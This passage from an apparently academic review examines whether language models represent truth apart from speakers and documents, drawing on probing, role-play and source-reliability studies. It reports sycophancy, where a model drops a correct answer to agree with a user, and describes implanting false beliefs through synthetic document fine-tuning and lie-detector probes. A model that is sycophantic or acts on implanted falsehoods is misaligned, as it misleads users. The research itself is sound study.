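A model cannot recognise a document as unreliable unless it has something to compare the document with. In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, a model cannot tell that "France, Rome" is wrong and "France, Paris" is right until it has learned which city goes with France, which is why memorization came first. Similarly, if a model has a persona for authors who get things wrong, it must also have stored something about the things they get wrong. The persona account therefore still requires information about events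 that is separate from information about documents.

One might object that a model can judge a document by its style. Language models do have such preferences. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Biographies of the same person in different styles gave different birthplaces, employers and other details. The model preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style version in 63.9% of test statements, and the well-spelled version to the badly spelled one in 59.5%. It preferred the newspaper version even when the test statement itself was written like a novel.

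Li, Cao and colleagues traced these preferences to agreement with other texts. They invented two groups of newspapers whose biographies of the same people contradicted each other. For some people, the corpus contained further biographies, most of which agreed with one group. For the others, it contained only one biography from each group. The model came to favour the group with more support, even for people with no further biographies. When both groups had equal support, it had almost no preference. The same method removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, and reversed it when nine in ten of the further biographies agreed with the novels. The experiment used fine-tuning on artificial data, so original training may work differently. But it shows how a model can come to use style as a shortcut after comparing what documents claimed.

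Errors that form a system are a more serious problem for the argument. The errors in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus are random, so the unreliable texts have only their mismatch with the stored attributes in common. Flat-Earth pages share much more, and a model can recognise one from its mentions of an ice wall and faked photographs, without comparing its claims with geography. The untruthful authors in Joshi and colleagues' equations also follow rules that a model can learn just as it learns the true ones. For errors like these, a model only has to learn which claims go together. It then has two bodies of claims and doesn't need to treat either as fact.

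The argument therefore works best for irregular errors, such as a typist's slips or a careless reporter's guesses. A persona built from such errors presupposes stored facts, which a persona built from a shared false doctrine may not need.

### Stored facts and the majority of reports

Even when a model has stored facts to compare a document with, those facts may only be what most documents reported. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this about their corpus, where a subject's true attribute is by definition the frequent one. If 99% of the texts gave Rome as the capital of France, a model trained the same way would store Rome and treat a text naming Paris as unreliable.

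The majority answer is often right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes how a model can outperform the experts it learned from by always giving its most probable answer, which amounts to taking a vote among them. This works if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, but not if most of them made the same mistake.

A model may do more than reproduce frequencies when the facts follow a rule. In a further test by Krestnikov, each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct solution and four times with different random errors. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% when all the solutions had the same length. The models could predict the correct solution from the problem, but not the random errors.

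How strong this preference appears depends on how researchers measure it. The usual method compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half of the texts are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each error 5%, so it ranks the correct answer higher in every comparison without preferring correct answers. In Krestnikov's original test with random errors, the 86-million-parameter models ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of comparisons but gave it only 59.0% of the probability. Krestnikov withdrew several earlier claims that rested on such comparisons.

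The preference also seems to be for what is predictable rather than what is true, since it generally disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule. Krestnikov then tried errors that varied but followed a hidden pattern, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to the correct product. In models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43–45%, below the 50% that would match the training frequencies. The correct solution was still more probable than the specific error the pattern selected. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or only become less confident in the correct answer.

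No rule generates the score of a football match, but a model can still depart from the majority of reports if it gives more weight to more reliable sources. Suppose City are as likely to win as to lose. Three fan blogs, each right 60% of the time, independently report a defeat, and the Courier, which is right 95% of the time, reports a win. Each blog's report multiplies the odds of a defeat by 1.5, so together the three multiply them by about 3.4. The Courier's report multiplies the odds of a win by 19. The probability that City won is therefore about 85%, although three of the four sources reported a defeat.

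The weight a model gives each source comes from that source's agreement with other reports, as it did in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment. A model can side with the Courier against the majority about one match because the Courier has agreed with other sources about hundreds of other matches. It could not do so if most sources were wrong about most matches in the same way, because an accurate newspaper would then look unreliable. Stored facts can be more accurate than a majority vote on each question, but they still depend on most of the record being right.

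Popular misconceptions are a natural place to look for such departures. After fine-tuning on unrelated questions, Joshi and colleagues' model answered most TruthfulQA questions truthfully, so it had probably already stored many of the correct answers. It is unclear whether those answers contradicted most of the relevant training text, because Joshi and colleagues didn't count how often the misconceptions and their corrections appear in it.

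Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models go by what is true or by what sounds true. They showed checkpoints of Olmo 3 a list of labelled claims, each obviously true or obviously false, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, models switched suddenly between the two ways of answering rather than steadily improving. Since the labelled examples fit either pattern, a wrong answer shows that the model picked up "what sounds true" from the prompt, not that it has no representation of what is true.

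*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests how well three methods can still separate true statements from false ones, using a model's internal representations, when the statements are reworded to look less like training text but keep their meaning. It concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. This favours the view that a truth direction partly represents a kind of document, because the rewording does not change whether a statement is true.

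## Whether representations of truth stay fixed when the speaker changes

When City lose a match, a newspaper reporter may write that they lost while a supporter who left early insists that they won. A quantity in a model that represents the result should stay the same whichever of them is speaking, but one that represents what the speaker would say must change. Researchers can therefore test a truth direction by changing the speaker, keeping the statement the same, and checking whether the statement's position along the direction changes.

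The test needs care because a speaker can also be a source of evidence. If a prompt contains the Courier's report, the model's estimate of the result should move towards a defeat, but it should not move just because the model now has to write as the supporter.

### What a representation must do to count as a belief

Philosophers often infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but a language model can't win or lose money, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's activations. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about things the model has had a good chance to learn. Coherence means it is logically consistent and unaffected by rewording, so that "City beat Rovers" and "Rovers lost to City" are classified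 the same way and "City did not beat Rovers" the opposite way. Uniformity means the same method of reading the representation works across subjects such as football, chemistry and geography. Use means the model relies on the representation when it produces text, so that altering it affects the output as a change of belief would.

An earlier study by the same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, shows that a probe can be accurate on some sentences without detecting truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that sorted true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

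Coherence does not solve the problem either. Researchers can only train and test probes on settled claims, and many properties coincide with truth on those claims. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". A direction that represented what a careful newspaper would print could also be accurate and coherent, since such a newspaper doesn't contradict itself.

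None of the four requirements concerns the speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. That stability matters more to the question of events and reports than any of the four requirements.

### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity on Llama-3.3-70B, a post-trained model from Meta. They collected true and false statements of five kinds.

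| Kind of truth | Counted as true | Counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | It is wrong |

They measured their probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

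Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But the probes reached only about 0.55 on two further tests, in which the user had expectations about the model's answers.

One of these tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated the questions, adding a biography of an expert user and the answer that user favoured. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, which it did 8.5% of the time, they counted the new answer as a lie. The comparison cases had the same biography and question, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

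It is debatable whether these were lies. A Stanford physics professor's opinion on a physics question is evidence, and a model that changes its answer may also have changed its estimate of what is true. The model changed its answer less often when it had been confident or correct at first, as one would expect if it were weighing the professor's opinion against its own estimate. A probe that doesn't flag such answers as false might therefore be reading the model correctly. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but the professor's opinion could have changed the model's estimate on those questions too.

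Ying and colleagues call the other test expectation-inverted lying. Its prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world," followed by true and false statements. Since the user now expects falsehoods, the researchers counted the true statements as the lies. A probe that followed the truth should then score close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they did neither consistently.

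A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every test, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that the model has a general truth direction after all. But this probe has to score "Paris is the capital of France" as truthful in an ordinary context and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest, even though the fact is the same in both. The direction it finds is therefore closer to "the honest answer in this situation" than to a marker of facts, and its scores change with the speaker by design.

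### How directions can differ and still agree

Other researchers had found that truth directions for different subjects lie almost at right angles to one another, and concluded that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues explain why angles can mislead. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without sorting any statement differently. They therefore compared two directions a and b with a measure that takes variation into account:

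cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how they vary together. Suppose there are just two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes' directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. The adjusted one is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the probes agree along the dimension where statements actually differ. In the real data, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one set to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

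Ying and colleagues also found some directions that worked for only one kind of statement and others that worked for several. After they removed the information that distinguished true from false statements of one kind, each probe for another kind still worked on that kind but no longer transferred to all the others. They conclude that general, partly shared and specialised truth directions coexist in the same model.

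The general direction does poorly on the requirement of use. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added various directions to the activations while the model compared a correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

over 1,024 factual questions. Specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general one lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 7%. These are small effects, and the questions were all factual, which favoured directions learned from factual statements. Still, a direction that makes answers slightly worse is a weak candidate for something the model relies on as its belief. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a mixture of specialised directions, useful for monitoring a model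 but not part of how the model decides what to say.

Post-training seems to have caused some of the difficulty with sycophancy by moving sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was trained only to predict text, but 0.62 in the post-trained version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Two Qwen models from Alibaba showed a similar pattern, but only with a different setting for training the probes.

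### Frodo and the One Ring

The transfer between empirical and fictional truth is a problem for the view that a truth direction marks events. Probes trained on statements about chromosomes and capital cities rank fictional statements by what is true in the novels. One of the fictional statements in the study by Ying and colleagues is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which never happened. Similarly, "Peter Pan cannot fly" is more accurate than "Peter Pan can fly" as a claim about the world, because no boy of that name has ever flown. If the probes marked what has happened in the world, they should rank the statement that contradicts the novel higher in such pairs.

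This suggests that the shared direction marks agreement with the relevant body of text, such as atlases and encyclopedias for a capital city, or J. M. Barrie's play and its retellings for Peter Pan. Atlases are reliable about Paris, so agreement with them coincides with truth, but the direction would work the same way if they were unreliable.

A good reply to this argument is that people who know children can't fly still say that Peter Pan can, because they take the sentence to be about the story. "In the story, Peter Pan can fly" is a fact about a real text, made true by what its author wrote. A model that interpreted the sentence the same way could have a genuine marker of truth that applied to stories as well as to the world. On this view, the transfer is evidence of how the model interprets sentences about fictional characters, and doesn't show that it confuses fiction with factual reports.

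A third possibility is that the probes partly respond to familiar wording. "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" looks like text from the model's training data, unlike "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark." *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* gives some reason to suspect this, since it reports a loss of accuracy after rewording.

The fictional statements cannot separate these explanations, because few of them involve a direct conflict between a story and the real world. A better test would use questions that a Harry Potter character and a biologist would answer differently, such as whether a winged horse is a living animal. If the marker followed whichever text was relevant, it should change when the Harry Potter character starts speaking.

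### What earlier sentences do to the marker

A statement's position along a truth direction also depends on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined this by placing a premise before each statement. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the statement "The children are wet." The models tested are now old: versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

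Many of the results match how a belief ought to behave. On one set of school science questions, a probe on a Llama 2 model gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.92 after supporting premises and 0.10 after contradicting ones. But irrelevant premises, and even strings of random characters, shifted its output a little over half as much as a relevant premise did. Probes trained on statements without premises did worse, and nonsense shifted their output about as much as relevant premises did.

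Schouten and colleagues also marked some premises as incorrect, for example by denying that New York is in the northern hemisphere, to test whether a model would rely on the prompt or on its own estimate of the facts. In its later layers, the post-trained version of OLMo depended more on what the prompt asserted than the base version did, so its representation of truth was more like a record of what the conversation had established. This representation also had some influence on later judgements, since shifting the premises along the truth direction in Llama 2 changed the probability of statements that followed from them by around ten percentage points.

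Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied much longer contexts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, attached both possible answers to each, and trained a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Their measure was the margin between factual and non-factual answers:

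margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, other answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions q. A positive margin means the probe ranks factual answers higher overall, and a negative margin means the ranking has turned round.

Lampinen and colleagues first used a game in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative. That might only mean that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. This probe had to find a direction that separated facts from falsehoods in both.

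They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, as if it had been the assistant in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. Its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, meaning that answers the probe had ranked as factual at the start now ranked as non-factual. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way.

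| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct on opposite day | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's representations swung back and forth as it took each side. The simplest explanation seems to be that they followed the part Gemma was playing. For persuasion to explain the swings, each speaker would have had to convince the model in turn.

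Stories had a much weaker effect. The assistant's representations of related questions hardly changed after it wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, like the model itself, but still much less than after the conversations. This is evidence that the marker does not simply follow the most recent text. The model seems to process the story's false statements as fiction and to classify claims about the real sun as it did before.

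Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations. They also read the representations after the model had answered, so they could not establish whether those representations cause its answers. The answer key for the consciousness questions treats the denial that Gemma has experiences as factual, though many philosophers would call that question open. The chakras conversation avoids most of this difficulty and produced the clearer reversal.

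Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may have too little information to support either a statement or its negation. An ordinary probe still has to classify such a statement as true or false. They trained separate probes to recognise true statements, false statements and statements that were neither, such as claims about the location of a city they had invented. They also trained the probes to identify which words in a sentence were relevant, instead of assuming that it was the last one.

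Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that truth and falsehood are not represented as simple opposites, and that "neither" has a separate signal. This matters for the speaker test because a marker that moves away from "true" may have moved towards "unknown" rather than "false". The meaning of the third signal is less clear. A model has read nothing about an invented city, but the city's name is also an unfamiliar string of letters, so the signal could reflect either a lack of information about the place or just the new word.

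The criticism of the labels applies to the whole probing method, because researchers label training statements according to what people know, not what the model has learned. If a model has never encountered the city of Bissau, a probe trained to classify "Bissau is in Congo" as false will reflect the researchers' knowledge of geography rather than the model's.

### A role, or facts kept apart from roles

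The reversals in Gemma have two possible explanations. The marker may track the role and so show what the current speaker would call true. Or the model may represent facts separately from roles, and the marker may change only where the conversation bears on the topic.

Both readings predict that the marker stays stable for general facts, so this stability doesn't favour the second. Someone who believes in the power of chakras still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so a marker that tracked this person's opinions would change for chakras and stay the same for sound. To separate the readings, one has to test topics where the role's beliefs contradict the facts, and check whether anything in the activations still distinguishes the factual answer.

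von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this with three post-trained models, including Gemma 3 27B. They had each model play 15 characters who deny basic facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each question they collected the character's false answer and the answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant. Most of the older probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B separated these well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. However, the true answers had all followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt.

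When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, several probes did much worse. One fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked the flat-earther's answer as the more truthful. Further tests suggested that most of the older probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which usually goes together with truth in a well-behaved assistant. This offers an alternative to the role reading, which the drop alone seems to support strongly. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct sum appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the older probes ranked the wrong sum higher more often than not.

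They then trained a probe on simple facts and their negations, and added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the obedient answer was the false one. On Llama, this probe scored 0.980 when the true and false answers followed different prompts and 0.976 when both followed the character's prompt. It scored at least 0.90 on all three models. This is good evidence that adopting a role does not erase the facts from a model's activations. While a model plays a flat-earther, for example, its activations still contain information about what it would otherwise say about the Earth's shape, and a simple probe can read it.

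The two lowest scores on Llama were for fictional characters, the Harry Potter wizard and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, both at 0.89. What is true in these stories conflicts with what is true in the world, and the probe's output still matched the world most of the time. A truth direction can therefore reflect more than what is true in the speaker's own text, though it seems to separate true from false less cleanly when the speaker is fictional.

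These results are harder to reconcile with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. Both teams trained their probes on wrong answers given under instruction, and both studied Gemma 3 27B. However, von Klinski and colleagues used a single short prompt and one question, whereas in the longer chakras conversation the assistant commits itself to the claims over several turns. The teams also trained on different material and read the activations at different points. Applying the better probe to the chakras conversation would show whether the facts were still represented and the first probe had missed them, or whether long conversations change something that short prompts do not.

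Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of giving a model a character, usually a historical one such as Charles Darwin in 1882, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scored statements on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered as that character every time they asked who it was, but false beliefs of the period still scored closer to 0 than to 1. The role had a small effect, since a prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods Darwin would have believed less than those of falsehoods he would have rejected.

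Changing the model's weights had more varied effects. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When Sturgeon and colleagues made this model state such a belief and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it maintained the belief just 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model maintained its claims 62% of the time. The narrow harmful training that causes emergent misalignment produced the largest shift. It raised the scores of statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed those responsible by 0.28 on average.

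So a role in the prompt changes what the model says much more than it changes the marker, while some kinds of training change both. von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements in this study appeared in the user's part of the conversation, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the assistant's part made no significant difference. They do accept that their probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is. After the light fine-tuning, false beliefs of the period averaged 0.43, well above ordinary falsehoods, possibly because many old books state those beliefs as fact. The training had added little to that score.

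These results favour the view that models keep facts separate from the roles they play, at least when the role comes from a short prompt. But von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, and they discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the true answer in their data is always the one the assistant would give. The assistant is itself a persona, so the stable marker could represent the opinion of one favoured, well-informed speaker rather than the truth. If so, emergent misalignment shifts the marker because it changes who that speaker is.

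One could test this with questions that the assistant reliably gets wrong. Suppose City lost a match but the assistant always says they won. A marker of the assistant's opinion would indicate a win whoever was speaking, whereas a marker of the event could indicate the defeat, provided the model had stored enough accurate reports of the match. Such questions are hard to find, because researchers would need independent evidence that the model has stored the right answer but does not give it.

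### Which models the tests cover

All of this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, and most of it concerns assistants.

| Work | Models | Any base models? |
|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, OLMo 7B | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, with checks on Llama and Qwen models of 3B to 14B | Yes |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B; Qwen3 14B for opposite day only | No |
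| Sturgeon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B; Qwen 2.5 14B for emergent misalignment | No |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | 16 open models | Yes |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | No |

The newest results, from September 2026, stop at 70 billion parameters because of computing costs. Larger models may not have steadier markers. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations, the smallest Gemma model hardly changed, the middle one changed clearly and the largest changed most. They suggest that larger models generally adapt more readily to context, though the smallest may just have been worse at following the conversation.

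The lack of base models matters more for a question about text predictors. An assistant has a default speaker, so researchers can test whether its marker stays with that speaker's view of the facts. A base model has no default speaker, because its training rewards it for continuing the Courier's report as the Courier would and the supporter's message as the supporter would. To test a base model for a fixed marker, researchers would have to give it documents by writers who disagree about the same event, then look for a quantity that stays the same across writers.

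## What models learn when reports and facts differ

What people write usually agrees with the facts, so a model that had learned only what people write would still pass most tests of factual knowledge. Researchers therefore look for text that departs from the facts, or write some and train a model on it, and then check whether the model's answers follow the text or the facts.

### Black sheep

Text can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. People who write about a black sheep tend to mention its colour, because black is unusual, but they seldom mention that a sheep is white. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this problem reporting bias in a 2013 paper on extracting general knowledge from text. In the text they examined, "murdered" appeared much more often than "exhaled", although people exhale far more often than they murder.

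Suppose that 5% of sheep are black, and that writers mention the colour of 40% of the black sheep they write about but only 2% of the white ones. The share of colour mentions that concern black sheep is then

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%

The same share would appear if 51% of sheep were black and writers mentioned both colours equally often. Colour mentions alone therefore aren't enough to determine the proportion of black sheep, just as the Courier's headlines alone weren't enough to determine City's winning rate. Other text can help, such as an auction catalogue that gives the colour of every animal. A predictor that represented how catalogues differ from stories could infer that black sheep are rare, while one that only counted colour words would estimate that about half of all sheep are black.

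Early tests on language models gave mixed results. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that the models of the time were better than raw counts at recognising common things that people rarely mention. But the models also overestimated how common very rare things are, sometimes exaggerating more than their training text did. In 2021 Cory Paik and colleagues compared the colours people see in everyday objects with the colours that text and language models associate with them. The models' answers were closer to the text than to what people see, and models also trained on images did better.

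Those models are several generations old, but repeating the questions on a newer model would reveal little about whether it corrects for reporting bias. If a chatbot replies that most sheep are white, it may have corrected for the bias, or its training data may have included a page that says so. A better test would use a frequency that no text states and that a reader would misjudge because of what writers tend to mention.

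Reporting bias also makes a sentence's probability a poor guide to its truth, because a dull truth can be less probable as text than a striking falsehood. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, use a comparison that can remove some of this effect. They measure how probable a model finds a claim y after a description of factual statements, and again after a description of non-factual ones:

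evidence(y) = log P(y | factual) − log P(y | non-factual)

If a claim's dullness makes it a thousand times less probable in both cases, the subtraction cancels that effect. On true and false statements in English, the claim's probability alone gave an AUROC of about 0.72, and the comparison gave 0.78. The comparison reached only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai.

The improvement in English suggests that the model's probabilities contain information about truth beyond how common a sentence is. But "factual" here describes a kind of text, so a model that had learned only which claims appear in encyclopedias and which appear in tall tales could produce the same result. In addition, the bias cancels only if it is equally strong in both kinds of text, and people who write down facts also choose notable ones.

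### Sources with a track record

A predictor could learn that one source is more accurate than another, and then learn more from its later reports. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with sources that differed only in a tag, a random string of six characters. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so any difference in how it treated them had to come from the experiment.

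The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training texts were definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as one that asked what xyz did and answered "Queen". Each definition and question was a separate text, so the model had to connect them across documents.

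In the first of two training stages, the model, Pythia-2.8B, learned from both kinds of text. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a mismatched definition might identify abc as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, which introduced new aliases for new people and were all correct, whichever tag they had. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

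The model answered more accurately about people introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference, averaged over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases, as small but significant. It was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss on the two kinds of definition was nearly identical, so the model had learned to predict the unreliable source's texts just as well, but it used them less when answering questions. Even a fairly small model can therefore predict two sources about equally well and still rely on one more than the other.

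The effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model took in wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad tag. This resembles accepting the Courier's misprint because the Courier is usually right. The effect also appeared in other language models, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. In language, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

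The model seems to discount facts from an unreliable source while learning them, rather than storing the source of each fact and discounting the fact when answering. Linear probes could not tell from the model's activations on a question about an alias which tag had accompanied its definition, except when the definition put the alias before the tag. Each training text changes the model's weights in a particular direction, given by its gradient. For definitions with the reliable tag, the gradient was more similar to that of the related questions, so learning the definition also helped the model answer them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure what causes the similarity.

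They also report a result they can't explain. The model identified the people behind the new aliases more accurately when the aliases carried a third tag, which it had never seen, than when they carried the reliable tag. On that test, at least, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

A source counts as "reliable" in this experiment if it matches the questions and answers, which are also texts and could be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

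Later work supports the general finding but limits its reach. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar result from a second group, Berglund and colleagues, and explains both results as inference about a source from facts scattered through the training data. However, in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the apparent credibility of false training documents made little difference. The model accepted the claims about equally often whether the documents were rewritten to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This is probably because all the documents agreed with one another. In the tag experiment, by contrast, one source in the training data repeatedly contradicted the answers.

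Models also weigh sources within a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to social media when the sources gave conflicting facts, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed the preference. A predictor that treated reports as evidence about an event should not do this, because repeating a claim adds no independent evidence.

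Some of the effect of repetition may involve no weighing of evidence. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that placing a sentence in a prompt makes a model more likely to produce it, even if it is false, such as "Tokyo is part of France." Across the 26 models they studied, the effect shrank as models got larger. It depends on 2–4% of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and switching these off greatly reduced the effect without harming performance. A tendency to copy could therefore lead a model to favor a claim that appears twice, regardless of how it represents the source.

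*The SMeL Test* (2025) found that when models were given a single untrustworthy document that answered a question, they often repeated its claim when they should have declined to answer. They did better when they had to choose between two conflicting sources. A model can fail in this way because it misjudges a source's reliability, or because it judges the reliability correctly but doesn't use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes these two causes.

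### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also make every report wrong. Slocum and colleagues did this by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model on many generated documents that present a false claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, with supporting evidence and consequences. Another language model then turned it into news articles, textbook passages and other documents. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

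The false claims affected more than the answers to direct questions. A model that had learned the cake claim used it when writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claims also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Some of these results may be less impressive than they look, because the documents described many of the claims' consequences and the models could have read about a few of them directly.

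When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Repeating one statement taught a model to recite a fact but not necessarily to use it, and eight times as much training did not help. Differently worded examples narrowed the gap. These results fit the common-cause argument, since one stored claim can help predict many different documents, whereas a model can predict repetitions of a sentence by memorizing the sentence.

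Most of the implanted claims also withstood challenges. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, agreement with the claims fell only slightly. Another model argued against each claim over four turns of debate, and the trained models often argued back. Extra reasoning also made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

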